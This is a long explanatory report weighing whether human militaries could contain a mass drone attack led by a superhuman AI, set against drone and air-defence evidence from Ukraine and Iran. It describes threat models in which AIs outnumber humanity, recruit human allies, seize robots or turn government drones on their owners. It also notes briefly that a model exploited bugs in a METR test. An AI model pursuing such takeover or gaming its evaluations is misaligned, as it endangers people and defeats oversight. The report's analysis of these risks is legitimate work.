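# Whether human militaries could blunt mass drone attack directed by a superhuman AI

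## What is being asked, and what drones, defences and AI can do today

Drones are aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with no crew on board. Armies have used armed drones for decades, but Russia and Ukraine have used them on a new scale. An estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in that war to drones. Human pilots steer most of these machines. Some writers on AI risk ask what would happen if a superhuman AI commanded a drone mass instead. A superhuman AI here means one better than the best humans at all the thinking a war needs: weapon design, planning, command and hacking. A drone mass means armed uncrewed vehicles, mostly cheap and expendable, in numbers large enough to exhaust or swamp a defence. The question here is whether human militaries could blunt such an attack.

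Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. If AI systems come to speed up their own development in a feedback loop, she expects the resulting systems to invent new weapons quickly and to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested, according to the same article. Cotra is talking about conflict in general, but drones make a good test case because armies already use them in very large numbers against defenders who shoot back. Nobody has fought a superhuman AI, so all the evidence is indirect.

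### Three things "blunt" could mean

People who disagree about the answer may have different outcomes in mind, and it helps to give each its own name.

*Military survival* means the armed forces keep enough units, weapons and communications to go on fighting. *Government survival* means some lawful authority can still give orders, and soldiers, police and officials still carry them out. *Population survival* means most people live through the attack and its aftermath, which could include months without electricity, clean water or fuel for the lorries that bring food.

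Without a qualifier, "blunt" here means that the armed forces and government keep working and most of the population survives. These three outcomes do not always occur together. In August 1945 Japan still had millions of soldiers under arms and a working cabinet, but air raids had burned large parts of its cities. France in 1940 lost its army and then its republic within weeks, but nearly all of its people survived the campaign. The outcomes also need different evidence. A trial in which guns and missiles protect an airbase tests point defence, the protection of a single site, so it is mainly evidence about military survival. It is weak evidence about population survival, which requires area defence, the protection of a whole region and the people in it.

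### The main kinds of drone

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers by its camera feed into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. A one-way attack drone resembles a slow, cheap cruise missile that flies a long way to its target and explodes there. The standard example is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia now builds in its own versions. Interceptor drones chase other drones and ram them or blow up beside them. Sea drones are low, fast boats full of explosives, and Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with them. Ground drones mostly haul supplies and wounded soldiers, though some carry machine guns or mines.

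The figures below are rough. Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of two or more, and the price depends on the buyer.

| Kind | Range | Load | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV | 10–20 km | 1–3 kg | $400–1,000 |
| One-way attack (Shahed type) | 1,000–2,000 km | 50–90 kg | $20,000–50,000 |
| Interceptor | a few tens of km | under 1 kg | $1,000–5,000 |
| Sea | several hundred km | 200–300 kg | about $250,000 |
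| Ground | 10–40 km | 100–300 kg | $10,000–30,000 |

*What happens when war gets automated?*, an essay from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, puts the cost of killing one Russian soldier by drone at around $1,000. That would buy one or two FPVs at the prices above, so the true cost, including misses, pilots and reconnaissance, is probably higher.

In this report, a swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another in flight. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that Ukraine's front has tens of thousands of drones, but people control most of them remotely and the drones don't really cooperate. Even ten thousand drones that each looked for a target would not be a swarm unless they worked together. A swarm could attack from several directions at once, repair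 its own communications network after losses and react as a group to the defender. Scharre expects such warfare to arrive over the next several decades.

### One drone against a layered defence

A layered defence uses several kinds of defence in succession, each of which tries to stop what the previous one missed. For example, if the first layer misses a Shahed drone heading for a power station, the next layer tries to stop it.

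The defenders first have to detect the drone, which flies low. The curve of the earth hides low aircraft from radar, so an antenna ten metres up can detect a drone at a height of 100 metres only within about 50 km, and hills or buildings shorten that range. At 180 km/h the drone covers 50 km in about 17 minutes. Ukraine fills the gaps between its radars with networks of microphones that pick up engine noise.

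Operators or software then combine the separate detections into one track, decide what the object is, estimate where it is going and assign a weapon to it. This takes time and attention, which run short when hundreds of objects appear at once.

Electronic warfare units may then try to jam the drone's satellite navigation or feed it a false position so that it comes down in a field. This works much less well against a drone that finds its way with its own camera and software. If the drone flies on, a ground crew can launch an interceptor drone, which needs enough speed to catch up and enough warning to get there in time. Gun teams along the route can hit the drone for little more than a minute at best, since a heavy machine gun is useful only out to a kilometre or two. Surface-to-air missiles reach tens of kilometres and could have engaged the drone much earlier, but commanders ration them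 because a single missile can cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars and they need the same stock against cruise and ballistic missiles. A drone that gets past all these defences is called a leaker.

Machines already make some decisions in air defence. Scharre notes that navies and armies have had systems with an automated mode since at least the 1980s, because people cannot react fast enough to several missiles at once. He also notes that Patriot batteries mistakenly fired on friendly forces in 2003.

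The arithmetic of layers favours the defender as long as each layer has capacity to spare. If N drones attack and three layers stop shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of whatever reaches them, then

leakers = N × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃).

Three layers of defence that stop 50%, 60% and 50% of the weapons that reach them will together stop 90%. Ukraine also intercepted 90% in March 2026, up from 80.2% in December, according to Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*. The share getting through fell by about half, so Russia would have had to send nearly twice as many weapons to land the same number. These rates presumably rest on Ukrainian military reports, which outsiders cannot easily check.

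The formula assumes that the layers fail independently. A clever attacker would look for anything the layers share, such as a radar picture or command network, and attack that.

It also breaks down at saturation, the point at which more drones arrive at once than the defence can engage. A defence that can engage 500 drones in the time a raid takes to fly past, and destroys 90% of those it engages, would let through 50 drones from a raid of 500. It would let through 550 from a raid of 1,000, because it could not engage the second 500. Doubling the raid would therefore multiply the number that get through by eleven. Real defences degrade less abruptly, but a 90% rate against today's raids is still no guarantee of the same rate against raids ten times the size. Defenders can also run out of ammunition over many nights without being saturated on any of them.

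### What a superhuman AI would add, and what it wouldn't

Superhuman skill would matter in four kinds of work: design, planning, hacking and coordination. In design, the AI would find cheaper airframes, better seekers and tactics that human engineers have missed. In planning, it would choose routes and timings that let drones pass through gaps in radar cover and reach the target together. Hacking would give it access to the defender's command networks, or to factories whose operators don't know they are working for it. Scharre expects the largest change in coordination. Armies have squads, platoons and battalions because no human commander can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, and an AI might not have that limit.

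Intelligence alone cannot produce motors, batteries or explosives. Somebody or something still has to mine and refine the materials, supply the energy and run the factories. Intelligence also cannot replace information that nobody has collected, such as how a new fuse behaves in freezing rain or where a mobile missile launcher parked this morning. Better reasoning can reduce the number of tests needed and get more information from each sensor, but people disagree about how much. They also disagree about how easily an AI could obtain factories through theft, deception or an ordinary contract.

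No system today meets the definition. Some evidence suggests movement towards the feedback loop that Cotra describes, but it is hard to interpret. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI performing far worse on real research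 work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Most drones in combat still had a human pilot, though some carried terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires. Command software was more autonomous than the drones themselves. Ukraine and Russia both had programs in service that select targets and direct forces, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States was reorganising to compete, and announced two commands with nearly the same name. U.S. Southern Command's *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes the first, announced in April 2026, as a unit for Latin America and the Caribbean, though some accounts, including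 Founders Pledge's, treat it as military-wide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the military-wide Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It needs legislation, and the Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The 2027 budget request already included about $74 billion for drones and counter-drone work combined, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

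METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. The tasks are mostly software problems with automatic scoring, and METR called values above 16 hours unreliable on the set it was using in mid-2026. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers scored runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test. METR's latest measurement, published on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some of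 the work but did worse on work that called for judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. No existing system could run a drone campaign, which would last weeks or months against an enemy who hides and deceives, with no automatic score to learn from.

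### Three views, and where they part

The *overwhelm view* is that a superhuman AI would defeat every human military, because it would have more drones than defences could engage and would coordinate them better than any human staff could. The *containment view* is that layered defences, adaptation and industrial mobilisation would wear the attack down, as they have worn down other new weapons. The *acquisition view* is that the answer depends on how the AI gets its drones. It would face a very different war if it had to build an arsenal in secret than if governments had already handed it theirs.

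Much of the disagreement is about quantities, such as how much a side gains from larger numbers and better coordination, and which side can replace losses faster. The speed of adaptation also matters, because a defence that takes months to counter a new drone may be too slow, and jamming may lose its value once drones steer themselves. People who think such an attack could be contained tend to cite bases and fleets that survived heavy attack, while their critics reply that cities and power grids are much harder to protect. The two camps also disagree about whether defenders could find and destroy the factories, launch sites and data centres behind the attack, and whether AI on the human side would be capable and trustworthy enough to offset the attacker's advantage.

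## The case that AI-directed drones would overwhelm human defences

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that even AIs of human ability could defeat humanity by outnumbering it and gathering more resources. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves aside their motives, supposes that a great many AIs are already working together against people, and asks who would win.

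### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by Cotra. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that can do roughly any job a person can do from a computer, and how much to run it. Training takes far more computing than running, so whoever trains the first such system will have enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic step on a computer. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy. Then

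10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. The copies would outnumber the active and reserve US armed forces by more than 100 to 1, and would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population by Karnofsky's rough count. They could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so he thinks their number could reach billions.

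The result depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that the AI arrives around 2036 and that running it takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central estimate for running the AI, and changing nothing else, would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky notes that adopting all her central assumptions would raise the total, though the AI would arrive later. The number also depends on how long training took. A developer who finished training in three months would have hardware fast enough to run more than a billion copies at once. All these estimates count only arithmetic operations, and memory or electricity could limit the number of copies first.

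Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. He thinks people would worry about a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. AIs could recruit human allies, rent servers through them and eventually build factories and weapons. He also expects people to do much of the building themselves because it is profitable. AI 2027, a forecast written as a story, describes this route in more detail.

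Even so, the 300 million copies would directly supply engineering, hacking and piloting, not drones. Piloting matters more than it may seem, because an FPV drone normally needs a trained person for its whole flight. An AI with millions of spare copies would have no shortage of pilots, though a copy in a data centre would still need a working link to its drone.

### Amodei's "unbeatable army"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones, with powerful AI controlling them locally and an even more powerful AI coordinating them worldwide. He writes that such a swarm "could be an unbeatable army", able to defeat any military and to suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around.

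Local control would let a drone keep fighting if it lost contact with headquarters, while a stronger AI would decide where the whole force went. Amodei expects AI research to make one country's drones far better than everyone else's. They would manoeuvre better, resist electronic attack better and be faster to produce.

"Millions or billions" is a wide range. At the prices given earlier, a billion FPV drones would cost $400 billion to $1 trillion, which a superpower could conceivably pay over several years. A billion Shahed-type drones would cost $20–50 trillion. So a force of a billion drones would either consist mostly of FPV drones, which fly only 10 or 20 km, or require an economy that AI had already transformed.

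Amodei is writing mainly about states misusing AI. The passage comes in a discussion of seizing power, where he ranks the actors who worry him: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He fears, among other things, that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In this scenario the AI obeys its owners, who may already have a treasury, an arms industry and a conventional army. He thinks only comparable AI could defend other countries, and he compares a war against countries without it to one between humans and mice.

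Amodei separately considers an AI that acts for itself. He thinks an "AI country" of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to, and suggests it could seize existing robots or build its own. But he rejects the idea that theory alone shows it would inevitably, or even probably, make that choice, and he says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or likelihood. In the drone-army passage, he warns of what might become possible, but he does not calculate how many drones would get through a layered defence.

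### Winning by means nobody can name

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect a superintelligence to crush humanity as easily as chess programs crush the best human players. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military.

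They don't claim to know how the AI would win. Their best guess is "weird technology" that people did not think was possible, as when the Aztecs faced guns, and they call the choice of method "a hard call", as quoted by Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. *AI can win a conflict against us* compares this to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen. An amateur cannot predict Carlsen's moves, since anyone who reliably could would play as well as he does, but the amateur can still predict who will win. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) also warns against treating ignorance of the details as grounds for optimism, which it compares to giving a lottery ticket a 50% chance because it will either win or lose. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90% without an aggressive policy response soon.

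This argument is about who wins, and drones are almost incidental to it. In the book's story, as Kraus summarises it, the AI steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. A perfect defence against drones would therefore not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, and their argument gives little direct support to the claim that drones in particular would break through. But in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi summarises a paper that names advanced drone swarms as a possible "superweapon", along with cyber weapons and new forms of electromagnetic pulse.

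### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the case for drones step by step. Put together, their reasons come to five premises.

| Premise | What it claims | What it would do to a layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| More drones | The AI fields far more than any military has faced | Saturates the defence or uses up its interceptors |
| Better drones | AI design makes each drone harder to detect, jam or hit | Lowers the share that each layer stops |
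| Faster redesign | New versions arrive before defenders have answered the last | Stops that share from recovering |
| Coordination without friction | The whole force follows one plan and adjusts together | Brings drones to the weakest point at the same moment |
| Surprise | Defenders misjudge the attack's timing, size or technology | Leaves the first raids facing an unprepared defence |

The effects of better drone design and greater numbers multiply. In the earlier example, three layers of defence stopped 50%, 60% and 50% of the drones that reached them, so 100 out of 1,000 got through. If better design cut those rates to 30%, 40% and 30%, about 290 would get through. If the AI also sent ten times as many drones, about 2,900 would get through, or 29 times the original figure, before counting any saturation of the defences. The case that drones would overwhelm human defences therefore doesn't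 require an extreme version of any single premise.

*Drone Wars Endgame*, a forum post about a fully autonomous army built from near-term technology, gives an unusually concrete example of how better design and coordination might combine. In its scenario, drones attack an armoured vehicle that carries an anti-drone gun or laser. Cheap scouts find the vehicle from beyond its range while other drones approach behind cover. Drones with rifles then shoot at its sensors and set off shells that fill the air with chaff and infrared decoys. While the vehicle's sensors are impaired, missiles reach it simultaneously from several directions.

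The author reviewed these ideas in December 2025 and found that many had held up poorly. Rifle-carrying drones had not caught on, missile-launching drones looked close to obsolete, and the blinding attack probably would not work. Tanks had turned out to be more vulnerable than the post assumed, since ordinary FPVs could destroy them. The author was roughly right that drones would threaten conventional armies but often wrong about how, which is a reason to be cautious about detailed forecasts from either side. The post also concludes that between two autonomous armies the defender would have the advantage if they were somewhat evenly matched.

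### Swarming as a change in command

The premise about coordination comes mainly from Scharre, who sees swarming as a change in command more than in hardware. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that team sports have about five to a dozen players a side, and that a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls would need a completely different kind of organisation. Robots could divide the balls among themselves, which in a war would mean sending the right drone to each target as the situation changed.

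Scharre thinks this could lead to what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for people to control. Commanders could change the general instructions but couldn't intervene in the fighting as it happened. Militaries might reluctantly accept this loss of control, because a side that kept people in every decision could lose to an enemy whose machines made worse decisions but made them faster.

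Scharre expects more drones with somewhat more autonomy over the next five to ten years. In 15 to 20 years, small swarms might scout or strike targets that humans had approved, and something like the battlefield singularity might follow in 30 or 40 years. Cyberwar would reach that point much sooner. Even after a battlefield singularity, he told 80,000 Hours, missiles and aircraft would need time to travel, so an exchange of missiles might last several hours and a ground invasion at least days.

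Scharre's dates are for human militaries, which are cautious about new weapons and slow to work out how to use them. A superhuman AI with its own factories might skip much of that delay, so the dates are weak evidence against the view that its drones would overwhelm human defences. They are stronger evidence if the AI has to take over drones that governments have already bought, because it would then start with whatever those governments had adopted. His point about distance applies whether the AI builds its drones or takes them over.

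### Which premises fail together

Five reasons make a stronger case than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each reason had a 50% chance of being true and that any one of them would be enough for the AI to win. The chance that at least one was true would be 97% if they were independent, but only 50% if all five depended on the same fact.

The premises are only partly independent. Better drones, faster redesign and surprise through unknown technology all depend on how much an AI can work out without slow real-world trials. If it needs many trials, all three premises weaken together. The number of drones depends mostly on factories and materials, so that premise could hold even if AI research proved disappointing. A large industrial state might satisfy it without a superhuman AI. Production also limits redesign, because an improved drone makes no difference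 until a factory has retooled to build it.

Drones can coordinate only if they have working communications or each carries enough computing on board. Without either, the AI would still have as many drones, but they would no longer fight as a swarm.

An AI would find it hard to hide the production of millions of drones, so a larger attack would be harder to keep secret. Governments might build the drones openly, however, and be surprised only when the AI turned them on their owners. People could also see every drone and still misjudge the software. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that misjudgements are especially likely between humans and AI because it is hard to measure what AIs can do, and he is writing about systems with only broadly human abilities.

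### From intelligence to victory

Critics dispute the inference that a cleverer AI would win. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, points out that in chess both players see the whole board, the rules are simple and the two sides start with equal forces. A general sees only part of the battlefield, and the enemy does things that nobody planned for. Smarter people may think of better experiments, but the results still surprise them, so the time and money that experiments take often limit progress. A rogue AI would also start far poorer than the governments it meant to defeat.

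The reviewer points to the Second World War, when Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, yet none of them gained much political power. Their ideas needed uranium plants and listening stations, which only governments could provide, and less brilliant politicians stayed in charge. The example is good evidence that ideas need industry behind them, but weaker evidence about an AI that wants power for itself, since Fermi and Turing were not trying to overthrow anyone.

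In response to the point about experiments, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in biochemistry a superintelligence would run advanced simulations and extract far more from existing data than people do. They expect it to over-engineer its inventions so that they worked despite remaining uncertainty, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make the hardest inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans.

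The answer applies only partly to drones. Simulation should work well for the shape of a wing, because engineers understand the physics, but it can't locate a hidden missile battery. Over-engineering drones with spare sensors and backup guidance makes each one more expensive, so the same budget buys fewer.

An AI might start with few resources, but people who think it would overwhelm human defences can point to small forces that beat much larger societies. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites the Portuguese captains whose ships, guns and skill at ocean navigation let them control sea lanes and extract concessions from far more populous states in Africa and Asia. Their success shows that a few people with better weapons can achieve a lot, although the captains mostly held coastal posts and shipping routes. Hernán Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs is a less clear-cut example, because he also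 had many thousands of Indigenous allies and the help of a smallpox epidemic. His allies do fit Karnofsky's expectation in Cold Takes that AIs would recruit humans.

The AI would also learn from each raid which drones got through and where the defenders' radars switched on, and with cheap drones it could afford raids that failed. The defenders would learn from the same raids, and they would have the wreckage to study.

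## The case that human militaries would contain them

An army that survives the first use of new weapons studies the wreckage, hides better and shoots more of them down the next time. On the containment view, a superhuman AI might do terrible damage with drones at first, but the damage would fall as defenders learned and as the AI used up drones faster than it could replace them.

Most of the work supporting this view is about drones or other new weapons controlled by humans. The research organisation RAND comes closer to the question by asking how war would change if intelligence were no longer scarce, but it considers rival states rather than an AI fighting for itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does discuss a hostile superhuman AI. In his reply to AI 2027, he argues that the defenders would also have advanced AI.

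### Dispersal, cover and skill

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that gains in firepower since 1918 have mainly hurt armies that could not or would not use a set of methods he calls the modern system. Armies developed these methods on the Western Front. In 1914 machine guns and artillery could already destroy any large body of troops that crossed open ground, but by 1918 armies had found ways to advance anyway. Soldiers spread out and moved in small groups from cover to cover while their own guns suppressed the enemy's, and defenders kept much of their strength well behind the front line.

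Operation Goodwood is one of his cases. In July 1944 three British armoured divisions attacked on a narrow front near Caen after a huge air bombardment. The tanks advanced in dense columns with too little infantry against a German defence many kilometres deep, and the British lost several hundred tanks in three days for a modest gain. Their numbers and bombing had not made up for their poor use of forces.

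In *Back In the Trenches*, Biddle (2023) applies the argument to Ukraine. He writes that the tools there are sometimes new but the results mostly aren't, because both armies adopted countermeasures that reduced the technology's net effect. For example, the tank losses that led some commentators to declare the tank obsolete have a precedent. The British began the battle of Amiens in August 1918 with more than 400 fighting tanks and had about six fit for action by the fifth day, yet armies went on building tanks for another century.

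Biddle explains the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive in the same way in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*. He argues that attackers have long been able to break through only when the enemy's defences are shallow, badly prepared or poorly supplied, or its troops won't fight. Russia met that description around Kyiv and Kharkiv in 2022 but no longer did by the time of the offensive. A 2023 analysis from CNAS, Scharre's think tank, also points to layered Russian defences and poorly coordinated Ukrainian attacks. It concludes that the claim that drones had made attacking almost impossible needs qualifying.

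Both accounts date from 2023, when artillery still caused most deaths. Drones have since taken over that role, and Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have transformed war because their numbers make it dangerous to concentrate forces at all. Davis and Biddle partly measure different things, since Davis looks at how armies have to fight, which has plainly changed, and Biddle looks at the results of the fighting. For containment, the results matter more. Two armies that can hardly gather a company of vehicles in the open without losing it have still kept fighting for years.

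But Biddle's theory also implies an advantage for the AI. He holds that how forces use technology often matters more than the technology itself, according to a summary by SIWPS, his institute at Columbia. A superhuman AI is by definition better than any human staff at planning and command, which are a large part of using forces well. Humans commanded both sides in every war Biddle studied. His evidence shows that skilled defenders can survive much better weapons, but not that they can do so when the enemy is also much more skilled.

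### Hiding and finding

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) describes air warfare as a long contest between hiding and finding. Aircraft try to reach their targets without being seen, while defenders try to detect them and conceal their own radars, launchers and troops. Each side suffers heavily if it lacks the equipment or training to both hide and find. Drones are no exception. They are vulnerable to fire from the air and the ground, they need costly equipment and trained operators, and an enemy can thwart them by hiding their targets.

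Calcara and colleagues tested the theory on Libya in 2019–20, the Syrian civil war and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and concluded that drones alone do not have revolutionary effects. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* similarly concludes from the same wars that drones worked well for skilled, well-equipped forces against much weaker enemies, worked less well against advanced air defences, and never won a war without troops on the ground.

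Events in Ukraine fit the theory at first. Turkish-made TB2 drones hit Russian columns in the opening weeks of the full-scale invasion, in February and March 2022, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) was written about drones like the TB2, which are large, fly at medium altitude for many hours, cost millions of dollars and are meant to return to base.

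A Shahed is built for a one-way flight, so its vulnerability matters only because it reduces the share that gets through, and it is cheap enough for an attacker to accept a low share. FPV drones weaken the point about costly equipment even further, and Karnofsky's AI copies could replace trained operators. The observation that a drone can't hit what it can't find still holds. That protects infantry in a cellar or a missile launcher in a wood, but not a power station, whose position anyone can look up.

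The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 is a harder test, because one side had some of the best air defences in the world. Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region in 39 days, according to Scharre's essay *خسارة حرب المستقبل* (roughly, "Losing the War of the Future", 2026). The attacks killed seven American service members, hit several radars and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, including an E-3 Sentry, a flying radar station worth about $300 million. That left the United States with only 15 E-3s. Missiles rather than drones hit the E-3, so the losses don't show what drones can do alone.

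American forces kept operating throughout, which supports the containment view as far as military survival goes. But Iran still hit some of the sensors the defence relied on to find drones, even though it averaged only about 113 drones a day. Scharre also notes that more than 13,000 American strikes did not stop Iran from firing back, presumably because it had hidden or buried enough of its launchers. The war therefore somewhat supports the claim that hiding works, but here it helped the side launching the drones.

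### What more intelligence cannot supply

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines war with far more capable AI, once human brainpower is no longer a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. RAND thinks the contest between hiding and finding would stay open even then, with no easy win for the finders. The report also covers command, cyber conflict and the trade-off between quantity and quality, where the researchers calculate that a larger force of cheaper machines can beat a smaller, better one.

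Its mathematical reason concerns sensor fusion, the work of combining reports from many sensors into one picture. Suppose three sensors each detect ten vehicles. Software has to decide which report from the first sensor describes the same vehicle as which reports from the other two, and there are

(10!)² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³

ways to match them. If the enemy adds ten convincing decoys, the number rises to (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶. Good software never tries them all, and with only two sensors it can find the best match quickly. With three or more, the general problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method which always found the best answer would also solve thousands of other famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

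NP-hardness is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. If that belief is right, it rules out a fast method that is always exactly right, but a finder usually needs only a good enough answer, and trackers find such answers every day. Edward Geist, one of the RAND authors, had already answered this point with Marjory Blumenthal in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019). They argue that the approximations sometimes give wrong answers, that tracking worsens rapidly amid noise and clutter, and that a clever hider could work out how to cause the errors deliberately.

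But planning a deception can be NP-hard as well. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) proves this for altering sensors so that a robot heads for a decoy, and its method needed more than 1.6 million variables on a grid of only 45 by 45 squares. *Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary* (2023) proves the same for fooling a surveillance system, yet its algorithm was accurate and scaled well in experiments. Both sides therefore face NP-hard problems, but this does not stop either side in practice.

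RAND's point about missing information is much stronger. Even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, as ScienceBlog summarises it. Suppose a defender has 10 missile launchers and 90 decoys. In Bayesian terms,

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the sensor reading would be for a real launcher and for a decoy. If a decoy produces exactly the same readings, the ratio is 1 and the AI learns nothing. Each object still has a 10% chance of being real, however intelligent the observer is, and the AI has to attack all 100 or gather better evidence.

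RAND imagines software, a "fog of war machine", that would create this confusion continuously. It would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real units when no satellite was overhead. It would also reveal a few real forces when that made the rest harder to interpret.

A superhuman AI could respond by looking more closely. Few decoys match a real launcher in heat, radar reflection and radio signals at once, and an attacker with plenty of cheap drones can send one to hover nearby and see whether anyone brings fuel. An earlier RAND report found that hiding objects from military AI with specially designed patterns is harder in practice than academic research implies, and that combining different kinds of sensor makes it harder still. It also says that cheaper, more ordinary methods of hiding are often more effective. How well decoys would fool a superhuman observer therefore depends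 on engineering, and the theory sets a limit only where the decoys are nearly perfect.

Deception also helps the attacker. In the Second World War, the Allies protected their invasion of Normandy by persuading Germany to expect a landing at the Pas-de-Calais. The defence in the earlier saturation example could engage at most 500 drones, and 50 of those got through. If the attacker adds 500 unarmed decoys that look the same, about half the defence's effort goes on decoys and 275 armed drones get through. Russia already mixes decoys into its raids on Ukraine. War on the Rocks argues that a defender's deception can misdirect an attacker's blows but gives no protection from those that land.

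The limits on information also affect command. RAND expects militaries to keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't. An AI that commanded millions of drones would face the same problem. Its drones might reason identically and trust each other completely, but they would still have to share what they had seen over radio links that an enemy could jam. RAND also found, in work reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, that AI could make military networks more resilient to hacking in the long term, though attackers would always get into some of them.

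### What containment depends on

Biddle, Calcara and the RAND team each argue part of the case for containment, but none of them argues all of it. The full case needs five premises, and there is a serious objection to each.

*Physical bottlenecks.* An AI that designs drones still has to get them built and moved into position. The warheads for a million Shahed-type drones would weigh 50,000 to 90,000 tonnes, and somebody would have to make them, store them and bring them to launch sites. FPV drones need far less material, but lorries or larger aircraft would have to carry them to within 10 or 20 km of their targets. All this takes time, warns defenders and gives them targets to bomb. The argument is much weaker if governments have already built the drones and connected them to the AI. It is also weaker if the AI can buy parts through ordinary companies, since few suppliers ask how a small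 electric motor will be used.

Defenders have repeatedly found answers to new weapons, but they need time. If they take three months to field a countermeasure and the AI changes its drone design every month, they will always be prepared for a drone that is three versions old. Those who expect militaries to contain the attack can respond that the attacker's factories also need time to retool, and that some defences don't depend on the details of the design. For example, a net over a road stops a first-person-view (FPV) drone whether a pilot or a computer steers it.

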